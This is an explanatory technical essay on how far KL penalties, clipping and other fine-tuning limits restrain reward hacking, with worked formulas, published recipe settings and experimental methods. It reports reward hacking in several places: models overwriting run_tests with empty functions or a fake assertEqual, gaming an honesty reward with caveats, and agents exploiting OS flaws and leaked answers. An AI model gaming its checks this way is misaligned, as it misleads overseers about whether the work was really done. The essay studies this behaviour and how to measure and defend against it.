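# How much the standard limits in fine-tuning restrain proxy exploitation

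## What a fine-tuning run optimizes and where its limits sit

After pretraining, a language model can continue a piece of text. Fine-tuning trains it further to answer questions, follow instructions and complete tasks. Much of fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score only approximates what the developers want, so when the model produces a bad answer that scores well, the optimizer makes that answer more likely too.

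Standard training code also limits the optimizer with a penalty for moving far from the starting model, clipped updates, a small learning rate, a stopping point, and sometimes a bonus for variety. Engineers added most of these limits to keep training stable or fast. Whether they also limit how far a model exploits a flaw in its score depends on where each one acts in the training loop.

### The pipeline and its two rewards

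Developers start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers and learns the question-and-answer format. Reinforcement learning comes next and takes two forms, which many pipelines run in sequence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score, for example by comparing the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known answer or by running unit tests on code.

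The proxy reward is the score that the run maximizes, whatever its source. The true reward, which some papers call the gold reward, is the quality the developers want. Experimenters measure it with a stronger or withheld evaluator that plays no part in training. Proxy exploitation, commonly called "reward hacking" or "overoptimization", means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not raise the true reward, or that lower it. It differs from overfitting, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. A model that exploits its proxy earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but those gains do not reflect a higher true reward.

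Coding tasks give the clearest examples. In the experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), the model can overwrite `run_tests`, the function meant to check its solution. Trained models wrote versions that return immediately, versions that print the test values without comparing them, and versions that define their own `assertEqual`, which never raises an error. The researchers count a response as reward hacking if it passes its own `run_tests` but fails the real evaluation function. They categorize responses that overwrite the tests and also solve the problem separately. These responses don't lower the true reward on that prompt, but training still reinforces the overwriting.

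*EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this behavior, keeps the two rewards apart in another way. It withholds a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and the model is not told that they exist. A program that only memorizes the visible cases will usually fail the hidden ones.

Lambert writes that models are "robust to over-optimization" in verifiable domains such as maths and code. This is believable for maths when the answer is checked against a stored number, because the model has little to tamper with. The claim seems too generous for code, because a model that can edit the tests or guess their contents can pass them without solving the problem.

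### Why repair by hand falls behind

Developers try to fix the score by locking the test files, adding hidden tests and throwing out broken tasks, but this is getting harder. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) that by spring 2026 "reward hacks and misconfigurations started outpacing our ability to filter or fix them". The company explained that it was producing training environments (tasks packaged with their scoring) faster than its systems could vet them, and that a person had to rule on each one that the monitors flagged.

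In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many caveats. In April Anthropic froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks, though human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms. In September Anthropic said that reducing reward hacking "becomes harder as models advance".

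*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of when exploitation takes over a training run, argues that some loopholes will stay in the training environments, where reinforcement learning can find and amplify them. Lambert describes a general trend toward more optimization steps, and also notes that many RLVR codebases have switched off the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The added steps put more pressure on the score, and many pipelines now have one less limit on how far the model can change in response.

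### One training step

The two most used algorithms for this kind of training are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced GRPO as a simplification of PPO. In both, the model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over possible responses to a given prompt.

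In each GRPO step, the current model writes a group of responses to every prompt in the batch (DeepSeekMath used 64 per prompt), and the reward model or checker scores each response. The algorithm then calculates each response's advantage, which measures how much better it scored than its group, by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Finally, the optimizer changes the weights so that tokens, the words or word fragments the model produces one at a time, become more probable if they appear in responses with positive advantages and less probable if they appear in responses with negative advantages.

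Suppose a model writes eight responses to a coding prompt, and each scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. One response solves the problem, one replaces `run_tests` with a function that does nothing, and six fail. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Because the advantage is calculated only from these rewards, the correct solution and the exploit both receive +1.73, and each failure receives −0.58.

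The problem is worse on hard prompts. If the exploit is the only success among the eight responses, its advantage rises to +2.65, so training reinforces a rare exploit most strongly when the model cannot otherwise solve the problem. Once all eight responses use the exploit, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. The reward then no longer reinforces the exploit, but it doesn't discourage it either.

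### Where each limit enters

The quantity that the optimizer raises at each step, averaged over the prompts in the batch, is

$$J(\theta)=\underset{i\,\le\,G}{\mathrm{avg}}\ \ \underset{t\,\le\,T_i}{\mathrm{avg}}\ \Big\{\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+c\,H(\pi_\theta)\Big\}$$

with

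$$\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})},\qquad A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

$q$ is the prompt, $o_i$ is the $i$-th of $G$ responses, $T_i$ is its length in tokens, $r_i$ its reward and $A_i$ its advantage. The two "avg" signs denote averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses in the group. $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its current weights $\theta$. $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the sampling policy, the recent copy of the model that generated the batch, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, a frozen earlier copy. $\rho$ is the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the sampling policy produced it. The last expression is the weight update in its simplest form, which the run repeats for a set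 number of steps. The formula includes an entropy term, $c\,H$, because some pipelines add one, but DeepSeekMath's objective does not have it.

| Component | Where it enters | What it is measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | $r_i$, inside the advantage | the other responses in the group |
| KL penalty | the term with weight β | the reference policy |
| Clipping | the clip function with range ε | the sampling policy |
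| Entropy bonus | the term with weight $c$ | nothing outside the current policy |
| Learning rate | η, in the weight update | nothing; it scales every update |
| Step count and early stopping | outside the formula | a fixed number, or a score that someone watches |

Only the KL penalty has an explicit link to exploitation. DeepSeekMath describes it as the standard way to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward at each token before computing advantages, while GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so anyone looking for it in unfamiliar code has to check both places. PPO also trains an extra network to predict rewards and uses the predictions as its baseline, while GRPO uses the group average.

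Clipping has another purpose, to prevent destructively large updates. With ε at 0.2, a token that had a probability of 10% in the sampling policy stops receiving upward pushes once it passes 12%. Clipping blocks only further movement in the direction the advantage favors, so a token that has moved the wrong way still gets its full correction. Lambert notes that if a run makes just one update per batch, the current and sampling policies are identical at the update, so ρ equals 1 and clipping never acts. DeepSeekMath trained with one update per batch.

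The entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability over several tokens instead of concentrating it on one. The learning rate, 1e-6 in DeepSeekMath, sets how far each update moves the weights.

### KL divergence, and the two copies of the model

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

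With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Take a prompt that allows only two responses, an honest attempt and an exploit. The reference policy $Q$ gives the exploit a probability of 1%. After some training, the policy $P$ gives it 50%. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.99), which comes to 1.96 − 0.34, or about 1.61 nats. If the policy goes all the way and always uses the exploit, the divergence is ln(1/0.01), about 4.61 nats. Order matters: with $P$ and $Q$ exchanged, the 50% case gives 0.64. The penalty in RLHF and RLVR puts the current policy first, and so charges heavily for responses that the reference policy hardly ever produced. (Real responses are far too many to sum over, so training code estimates the divergence from the sampled tokens.)

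The KL penalty depends on how rare a response was under the reference policy, regardless of how bad the response is. Fully adopting a brilliant solution that the reference policy produced 1% of the time requires 4.61 nats of KL divergence, while fully adopting an exploit that it produced 10% of the time requires only 2.30.

Everything in this calculation refers to the reference policy, which is easy to confuse with the sampling policy. DeepSeekMath's pseudocode separates the two with nested loops. The outer loop sets the reference policy, which then stays fixed for many batches, and many pipelines set it only once, at the start. The inner loop replaces the sampling policy before every batch. A limit measured from the reference policy therefore responds to all of the model's change since the last reset, while clipping responds only to change within the current batch. A token that grows 10%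 more likely with each batch never reaches a clipping range of 0.2, yet its probability rises from 1% to 45% in forty batches.

Names in real code do not make clear which policy a KL value is measured against. In Lambert's sample implementations, the training log includes `approx_kl`, which is computed relative to the sampling policy, so it can stay near zero throughout a run that ends far from its reference policy.

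### Bounding, delaying and incidental limits

Without limits, the share of responses that exploit the proxy typically starts low, rises steeply once the optimizer has some exploiting responses to reinforce, and levels off near 100%. A bounding limit lowers the level at which the share settles, however long the run continues. A delaying limit makes the rise happen later but doesn't change the final level. An incidental limit affects how smoothly or quickly the training code runs but doesn't change the share at any given training step.

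The onset step measures how long exploitation is delayed. It is the first step at which exploitation reaches a stated share of responses, which Deng and colleagues set at one half. Across 325 runs on coding tasks, they found that a model that exploits more often before training does not necessarily reach onset sooner. The learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the prompts all shifted the onset step. When they used a simulator to choose curricula from the same set of tasks, models trained for 96.6% longer before onset.

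A delay of that size helps if the run ends before the new step at which exploitation begins, but it helps little if the developers later decide to train for twice as long. It also makes experiments harder to interpret. If a run with a limit in place stops at step 200 with hardly any exploitation, the limit may have capped exploitation, or exploitation might have started to climb at step 250 had the run continued.

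## Which limits published training recipes use

According to technical reports, the usual recipe in 2022 included a KL penalty, which developers had adopted to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model. By 2026 many developers had removed it. Between those years they added other limits, but most of these restrict how far the policy moves from the sampling policy, and developers usually say they use them to keep training stable.

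### From InstructGPT to long reasoning

Early RLHF recipes added the KL penalty to the reward, according to the literature review in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), a study of KL penalties. The best known is InstructGPT, which OpenAI published in 2022 with a β of 0.02 and a clipping range of 0.2. OpenAI wrote that the penalty was meant to reduce over-optimization of the reward model. DeepSeek kept the penalty for the same purpose in DeepSeekMath, with a β of 0.04.

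Developers began to drop the penalty in 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model showed how much RLVR could gain from long written reasoning. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists five projects that trained without the penalty (Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo) and two that kept it (Light-R1 and Logic-RL). The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty could significantly restrict growth in response length, but the two projects that kept it also reported substantial improvements.

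The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a direct test of the penalty. The Skywork team trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in stages, starting with a β of 0.001. In the second stage, the penalty pulled the policy back toward the reference policy, and the KL divergence fell rapidly toward zero. The model's score on AIME 2024, a maths competition, levelled off, and the team decided to train without the penalty.

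Mistral, a French AI company, dropped the penalty because it barely restrained the model, whereas the other developer had found it too restrictive. In *Magistral* (2025), the report on its first reasoning model, Mistral wrote that under GRPO "the policy diverges substantially regardless", and that the penalty did not justify the compute needed to maintain a second copy of the model. Neither finding concerns exploitation, and differences in β, starting model or code might explain why they disagree.

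### What current reports specify

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its data and code along with its models, gives the fullest account. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 wrote that removing the penalty "allows less-restricted policy updates". It called removing it common practice and cited GLM-4.5, from the Chinese laboratory Zhipu AI, among the precedents. Ai2's previous recipe, in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), used a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5e-7, and the learning rates for Olmo 3 are two to four times as high. Ai2 already used verifiable rewards for OLMo 2, so the switch from reward models to checkers can't fully explain why it loosened the limits.

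Ai2 has not abandoned the penalty everywhere. DR Tulu (2025), its model for writing long research reports, trained with a β of 0.001.

Zhipu removed the KL penalty from the training of its next major model as well, "to accelerate RL improvement" (*GLM-5*, 2026). The β of 2 listed in that report is a threshold for discarding tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, and is unrelated to a KL penalty. Zhipu also describes this training as entirely on-policy. If that means one update per batch, the published clipping range never takes effect.

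Memory limits can rule out the penalty before anyone considers exploitation. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) trained a reasoning model for science and maths without the penalty because its two H100 graphics processors could not hold both the policy and the reference policy.

DeepSeek kept the KL penalty in the formula but varied its strength by task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak penalty, or none, can improve performance in domains such as mathematics. It also corrects the estimate of the KL divergence to stabilize training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes its GRPO settings only as "closely aligned" with those in DeepSeek's earlier research. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, released in September 2026, describes the whole procedure as "fixed and unremarkable" and credits essentially all of the gains to better tasks and environments.

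In the table, a dash marks a value that the developer leaves out of its description of the RL algorithm.

| Recipe | KL weight β | Clipping range, down / up | Learning rate | Steps | Stated reason for the KL choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | 0.04, with reference resets | – | 1e-6 | – | mitigates over-optimization |
| *Magistral* | none | – / 0.26 to 0.28 | – | – | policy diverges anyway; compute cost |
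| *DeepSeek-V3.2* | varies by domain; weak or none for maths | – | – | "thousands" | better performance |
| *Olmo 3*, 7B Think | none | 0.2 / 0.272 | 1e-6 | 1,400 | less-restricted updates |
| *Olmo 3*, 32B Think | none | 0.2 / 0.272 | 2e-6 | 750, later 2,300 | less-restricted updates |
| *GLM-5*, reasoning stage | none | 0.2 / 0.28 | – | – | faster improvement |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | – | – | – | – | – |
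| *Aryabhata 2* | none | wider upward, no value | – | – | GPU memory |
| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | – | – | – | – | – |

Developers who removed the penalty usually also widened the upper side of the clipping range. With an upper range of 0.28, a token that had a probability of 10% in the sampling policy stops receiving upward pushes at 12.8% instead of 12%. DAPO introduced this change. Mistral adopted it to keep the model's outputs varied, and adjusted the upper range between 0.26 and 0.28 during the run to hold entropy steady. None of the objectives printed in the Magistral, Olmo 3, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 reports includes an entropy bonus, although Mistral experimented with one.

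Training also runs for longer, and the compute budget often determines when it ends. Ai2 first released its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps, then continued training to 2,300 steps for Olmo 3.1. It stopped there because it had run out of compute, and noted that performance "had not yet fully saturated". In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, DeepSeek merges checkpoints from several finished runs and starts new RL runs from the merged model, so the length of one run no longer limits the total amount of optimization.

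The limits that developers have tightened mostly deal with stale data. Laboratories now keep their processors busy by letting the model generate responses while training continues, so some responses come from versions that are several updates old. DeepSeek discards tokens that are too stale, and Zhipu discards tokens whose probabilities have moved too far since the model generated them. A similar filter in DeepSeek-V3.2 removes whole responses with negative advantages if the current policy has become much less likely to produce them. An exploit that scores above its group's average has a positive advantage, so this filter never removes it.

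Academic experiments often use older settings. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (November 2026), a study of maths and code training, uses a frozen reference policy and a KL penalty with a weight (β) of 0.04, the same weight as in DeepSeekMath. Results from small experiments may not apply to a production pipeline if only one of the two has the penalty.

### KL terms with a different reference

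A KL term in a training formula doesn't necessarily hold the model near its starting point. Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory that develops the Kimi models, kept a KL-type term to stabilize learning. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026), a paper on reference resets, gives a Kimi-style loss that is equivalent to

$$L_t(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r(x,y)-b_t(x)-\frac{\ln \pi(y\mid x)-\ln \pi_t(y\mid x)}{\eta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

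Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response, $r$ its reward, $b_t$ a baseline for the prompt, and $\pi_t$ the policy at the start of the current round. The parameter $\eta$ controls how far the policy should move in one round, and is not the learning rate. The loss reaches zero when each response's log-probability has changed by $\eta(r - b_t)$. The next round starts from the new policy, and the loss does not depend on how far the model moved in earlier rounds.

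Suppose η is 0.5, an exploit scores 1, an honest attempt scores 0, and the policy initially chooses the exploit 1% of the time. If every round reaches its optimum, the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, per round. The exploit passes 50% in the tenth round and 99% in the nineteenth. A smaller η would only add rounds, so the term can slow exploitation but can't limit how far it eventually goes.

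DeepSeek and Zhipu also use KL divergence for a different purpose, on-policy distillation. They first train several "teacher" models with reinforcement learning, then train the final model to match them on text it writes itself. The loss in *DeepSeek-V4* is a weighted sum of the KL divergences between the final model and more than ten specialist teachers. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has over forty teachers. Zhipu uses checkpoints from earlier training stages as teachers, to recover skills that the model lost in later stages.

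This loss looks much like a KL penalty, but most of the teachers have already been trained with reinforcement learning. If a coding specialist has learned to exploit its tests, distillation will pull the final model toward the exploit.

### Where developers act against exploitation

Since the KL penalty fell out of favor, developers have mostly tried to limit exploitation by changing the reward and the environment. One exception is DeepSeek-R1, for which DeepSeek limited the number of training steps that used preference rewards because longer training with them led to reward hacking.

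In its general training stage, Zhipu combines scores from fixed rules, reward models and language models acting as judges. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Reward models score more consistently than language model judges, but Zhipu considers them more susceptible to reward hacking. DeepSeek stopped using conventional reward models in DeepSeek-V4. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy itself acts as the judge, following a written rubric, and DeepSeek also trains its judging with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but a judge that shares its weights with the policy might also share its blind spots and so miss some of its exploits.

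*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shows how much agent training now relies on the environment to prevent reward hacking. It reports that agents "frequently" attempted reward hacking during training. Some exploited recently disclosed vulnerabilities in the operating system, and some obtained leaked answers through servers that distribute software packages. DeepSeek responded by restricting what each sandbox, the isolated computer in which an agent works, could access and which network connections it could make. It also has a separate agent inspect new coding tasks for ways to cheat before they enter training. These measures remove particular exploits but don't limit how strongly the optimizer reinforces an exploit that gets past them.

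### The case for looser limits

The main argument for removing the penalty is that a correct checker leaves little to exploit. A reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on, which is a good reason to keep the policy near them. A program that compares an answer with the known solution works equally well on unfamiliar responses. If the checker is right, a policy that scores well has become better at the task, even if it has moved far from its reference.

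The argument holds for a correct checker, but many checkers in these pipelines have gaps. For several of its coding datasets, Ai2 had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write both a solution and the test cases. It kept problems where the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and deleted the tests the solution failed. If the solution contains a mistake, this can delete the test that would have caught it. When no known solution passed a test but enough of them agreed on the output, Mistral changed the test's expected output to the most common one. Both are sensible ways to clean a large dataset, but neither guarantees a correct checker. The agents that DeepSeek caught looking up leaked answers could have passed even a perfect set of tests.

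Ai2 also trained without a penalty on prompts that this argument doesn't cover. About a fifth of the prompts in its reasoning dataset are general chat, which an AI judge scores. Ai2 wrote that removing the penalty "does not lead to over-optimization or destabilized training".

The published benchmark scores give this some support. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 50.6 to 52.1 on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark with a different judge, and from 28.3 to 41.6 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. A model that had mainly learned to exploit its training scores would probably not have improved on both. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the model's score barely changed, from 75.1 to 75.2. But benchmark averages can rise while a minority of responses exploit the judge or the tests, so the scores don't measure how often that happened. They also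 come from a run of 1,400 steps, and the KL divergence was still growing during training.

The second argument is that the penalty slows learning. Skywork's experiment and Open-Reasoner-Zero's finding on response length support this, and DeepSeek reports better results in mathematics with a weak penalty or none. This is a good reason to remove the penalty when the score is trustworthy. The argument is much weaker when the score is flawed, because removing the penalty to speed up useful changes may also speed up exploits.

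### What developers leave out

Closed laboratories publish much less about their optimizers. OpenAI listed the main settings for InstructGPT in 2022, but no comparable list seems to be public for the current GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The system cards for new models mainly cover capability and safety tests and tend to describe training only in general terms. Outsiders sometimes learn more about the exploitation than about the limits meant to restrain it. Anthropic, for example, described its faulty training environments without saying whether a KL penalty was in force when its models trained on them.

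Developers that release a model's weights don't always publish its full training recipe either. DeepSeek published its KL weight and learning rate in 2024. In 2025 it printed the full objective for DeepSeek-V3.2 without values for β or ε, and in 2026 it referred readers to its earlier work. A missing β doesn't mean that β was zero, and a KL term in a printed formula doesn't prove that the penalty was active. The DeepSeek-V3.2 formula includes a KL term, but DeepSeek says that leaving it out can work better for mathematics.

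## How to test whether a limit holds back proxy exploitation

A training recipe can include a KL weight or a clipping range without evidence that it restrains exploitation. To test a limit, experimenters need a true reward they can calculate for every response, and runs that differ only in that limit. Some plot the true reward against the model's distance from its starting point. Others plant a loophole and count how often the model uses it.

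### True reward against distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard way to plot overoptimization. Paying people to grade every response would have cost too much, so the researchers, at OpenAI, replaced human graders with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as the better. The researchers used these labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and scored its responses with the gold model. Because the gold model had supplied all the labels, its score was the true reward by construction.

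With PPO and no KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising during training, while the true reward rose, peaked and fell. The researchers fitted the true reward with the curve

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}.$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning, and $R$ is the gain in true reward since then, in standard deviations of the gold score. A larger α means a larger gain at any distance, and a larger β means an earlier and steeper decline. This β is fitted to the results of a run and is unrelated to the KL weight β, which developers choose before a run. One reason to use the square root is that when rewards have a fixed maximum, the possible gain is at most proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, as Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derive in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

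For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.5, the curve peaks where its slope, α − β − β ln d, equals zero, which is at d = 2.72, or a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. The gain there is 1.36. Beyond the peak the true reward declines, and at d = 7.39, or 54.6 nats, the model is no better than when it started. The decline can't be detected from the proxy reward, which is still rising.

The peak's position is sensitive to the proxy's quality. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models had a smaller β, while α barely depended on their size. If β in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from 7.4 to 20.1 nats and the gain rises to 1.79. A KL threshold that worked with one reward model may therefore be far too loose or too strict for another. The policy's size affected the peak's position much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true reward and gained less than a smaller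 one, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The amount of preference data also matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a similar design in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and found that the highest achievable true reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In their theory, the KL divergence worth allowing grows with the logarithm itself, so ten times as much data raises it by only about 2.3 nats. But they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy with reinforcement learning.

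The curve can't describe the very start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, so the experiment can't detect errors caused by differences between the gold model's labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

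To test a limit, experimenters plot true reward against the model's distance from its starting point, with and without the limit. If the limit only keeps the model closer to its starting point, the limited runs follow the same curve but end earlier on it. This can help if they end near the peak, but stopping training early would have the same effect. If the limit steers the model toward better changes, true reward is higher at every distance.

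Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made this comparison for a 1-billion-parameter model that summarizes Reddit posts. They plotted the gold score against the KL divergence for a range of KL weights, and again for runs that periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. The runs with resets reached gold scores that none of the fixed-reference runs matched. A single fixed-reference run would not have been enough for this comparison, because its KL weight might have been badly chosen.

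### Best-of-n, and why equal KL is not equal optimization

Gao and colleagues also studied best-of-n sampling, which applies optimization without training. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n puts more pressure on the proxy. The true reward follows a different curve,

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),$$

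with its own fitted α and β. It peaks at d = α/2β, where the gain is α²/4β. (A caption in the paper labels α/2β as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The researchers chose this form from data up to n = 1,000, then tested it on new data up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the true reward well.

They calculated the distance with a formula that many papers use:

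$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 1,000 this gives 5.9 nats, and for n = 60,000 it gives 10.0. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward would peak at 4 nats, which takes about 150 responses per prompt, and return to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million. Best-of-n is therefore unlikely to reach 16 nats in practice, while a long training run can go much further than best-of-n.

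*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses a simple counterexample to show that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. If a model can give only two responses, each with probability one half, always choosing the better one gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The true divergence never exceeds that, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same response rarely appears twice among the n samples, as with long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound under more general conditions.

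The difference matters for exploits. Suppose again that a model can give only an honest response or an exploit, and that the exploit has a probability of 1% and always scores higher. With n = 1,000, best-of-n almost always returns the exploit, and the true divergence is 4.61 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats, more than this model could reach even if it always gave the exploit.

The same KL divergence, even when measured exactly, can represent very different amounts of optimization. Best-of-n only chooses among responses from the initial policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In PPO, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced. Without a penalty, PPO's divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and it is far larger than best-of-n's at the same gain or decline.

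Some of that divergence affects neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. For example, a model may learn to open its answers with a different phrase that both reward models score the same as the old one. A small, well-targeted change can also alter the model's behavior a great deal while adding little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward, PPO and best-of-n looked much more alike, although PPO at first needed a higher proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward and then reached a higher peak.

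A test of a limit should measure proxy reward, true reward and KL divergence, because a limit can change how the policy diverges from its starting model. With a KL penalty, for example, the policy got more proxy reward at a given KL divergence, but its true reward did not measurably increase. Someone who tracked only proxy reward and KL divergence would have concluded that the penalty improved training.

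### Planting a loophole and changing one limit

The curves suit reward models, whose errors tend to build up gradually. In a coding task with a loophole, exploitation is easier to count, since a response either uses the loophole or doesn't. This allows a more direct experiment, called an ablation, in which experimenters remove or change one part of the training setup and keep the rest the same.

The experimenters first plant a loophole whose use they can detect, such as a test file that the model can edit. They then train without the limit and check that the model learns to exploit the loophole. Without this baseline, a result of zero exploitation would not show that the limit works, because the model might never have found the loophole even with no limit.

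Testers also need to define exploitation before the runs start. The narrowest definition counts responses that earn the proxy reward without the true reward. Deng and colleagues use a broader one that also counts failed attempts and correct solutions that come with a weakened test function. A model that solves every problem but always disables the tests would score 0% under the narrow definition and 100% under the broad one. Such a model would probably start to fail on harder problems without anyone noticing.

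Keeping the true reward out of training also means not using it to choose the best checkpoint or tune the KL weight. Developers don't have a perfect measure of quality in practice, so a limit that needs one to work will look better in the experiment than it would in a real pipeline.

Next, the experimenters change one limit and keep the starting model, prompts, learning rate and number of responses per prompt the same. Production recipes are poor evidence for the effect of a single limit because many developers removed the KL penalty and widened the clipping range at the same time. Careful experiments can also change two things at once. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares two mixtures of fine-tuning data. With both, the checker accepted more responses after reinforcement learning, but fewer were correct. The paper also notes that the mixture changed both how often the model exploited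 the checker at the start and how it responded to updates, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

Each setting needs several runs with different random seeds, which determine the responses the model samples, because chance strongly affects when a model first finds an exploit and how quickly training reinforces it. Deng and colleagues ran eight recipes ten times each, then used five runs of each recipe to predict the median step at which exploitation began in the other five. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the least predictable recipe. If a limit seems to delay exploitation from step 200 to step 240 in five runs, chance could easily explain the difference.

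For every run, the experimenters record the onset step, the final exploitation rate and the true reward throughout. Formally, the onset step is

$$t_\tau=\min\{t: H_t\ge\tau\},$$

where $H_t$ is the share of responses at step $t$ that exploit the loophole and τ is the chosen threshold. Some runs never reach the threshold. Deng and colleagues assign these the last step of training, so in an experiment of 400 steps, a run that never exploits counts the same as one that crosses the threshold at step 400. One of their recipes used a lower learning rate than the others, and its onset could be predicted with no error at all, probably because most of its runs never reached the threshold. It is better to report the number of such runs separately, since they are the ones in which the limit may have worked best.

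The final exploitation rate is meaningful only if it has stopped changing, so runs with the limit should continue well past the point where exploitation levels off in the baseline, ideally for several times as many steps.

### Comparing runs at equal true performance

A limit that slows all learning also delays exploitation. For example, a model trained without a limit might reach a true reward of 0.60 at step 100, when 5% of its responses exploit the loophole, and pass 50% exploitation at step 200. A limit that halves the speed of learning would move these points to steps 200 and 400. At step 200, the run with the limit would look much safer, with 5% exploitation instead of 50%. But at a true reward of 0.60 both models exploit equally often, and the developers could have had the same model in half the time by stopping the run without the limit at step 100.

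Some developers removed the KL penalty to speed up learning. Lambert notes that with a higher penalty, a model may need more steps to reach the same KL distance. In a comparison at a fixed step count, this delay would look like a restraint on proxy exploitation.

A strong limit can also hold back useful learning without reducing exploitation. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a study of how exploits spread between prompts, describes a setting where training with little or no KL penalty made exploitation slightly less common. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed that improvement and cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821, averaged over ten seeds. The penalty had pulled the policy back toward the starting model, which was less accurate and exploited the proxy slightly more often.

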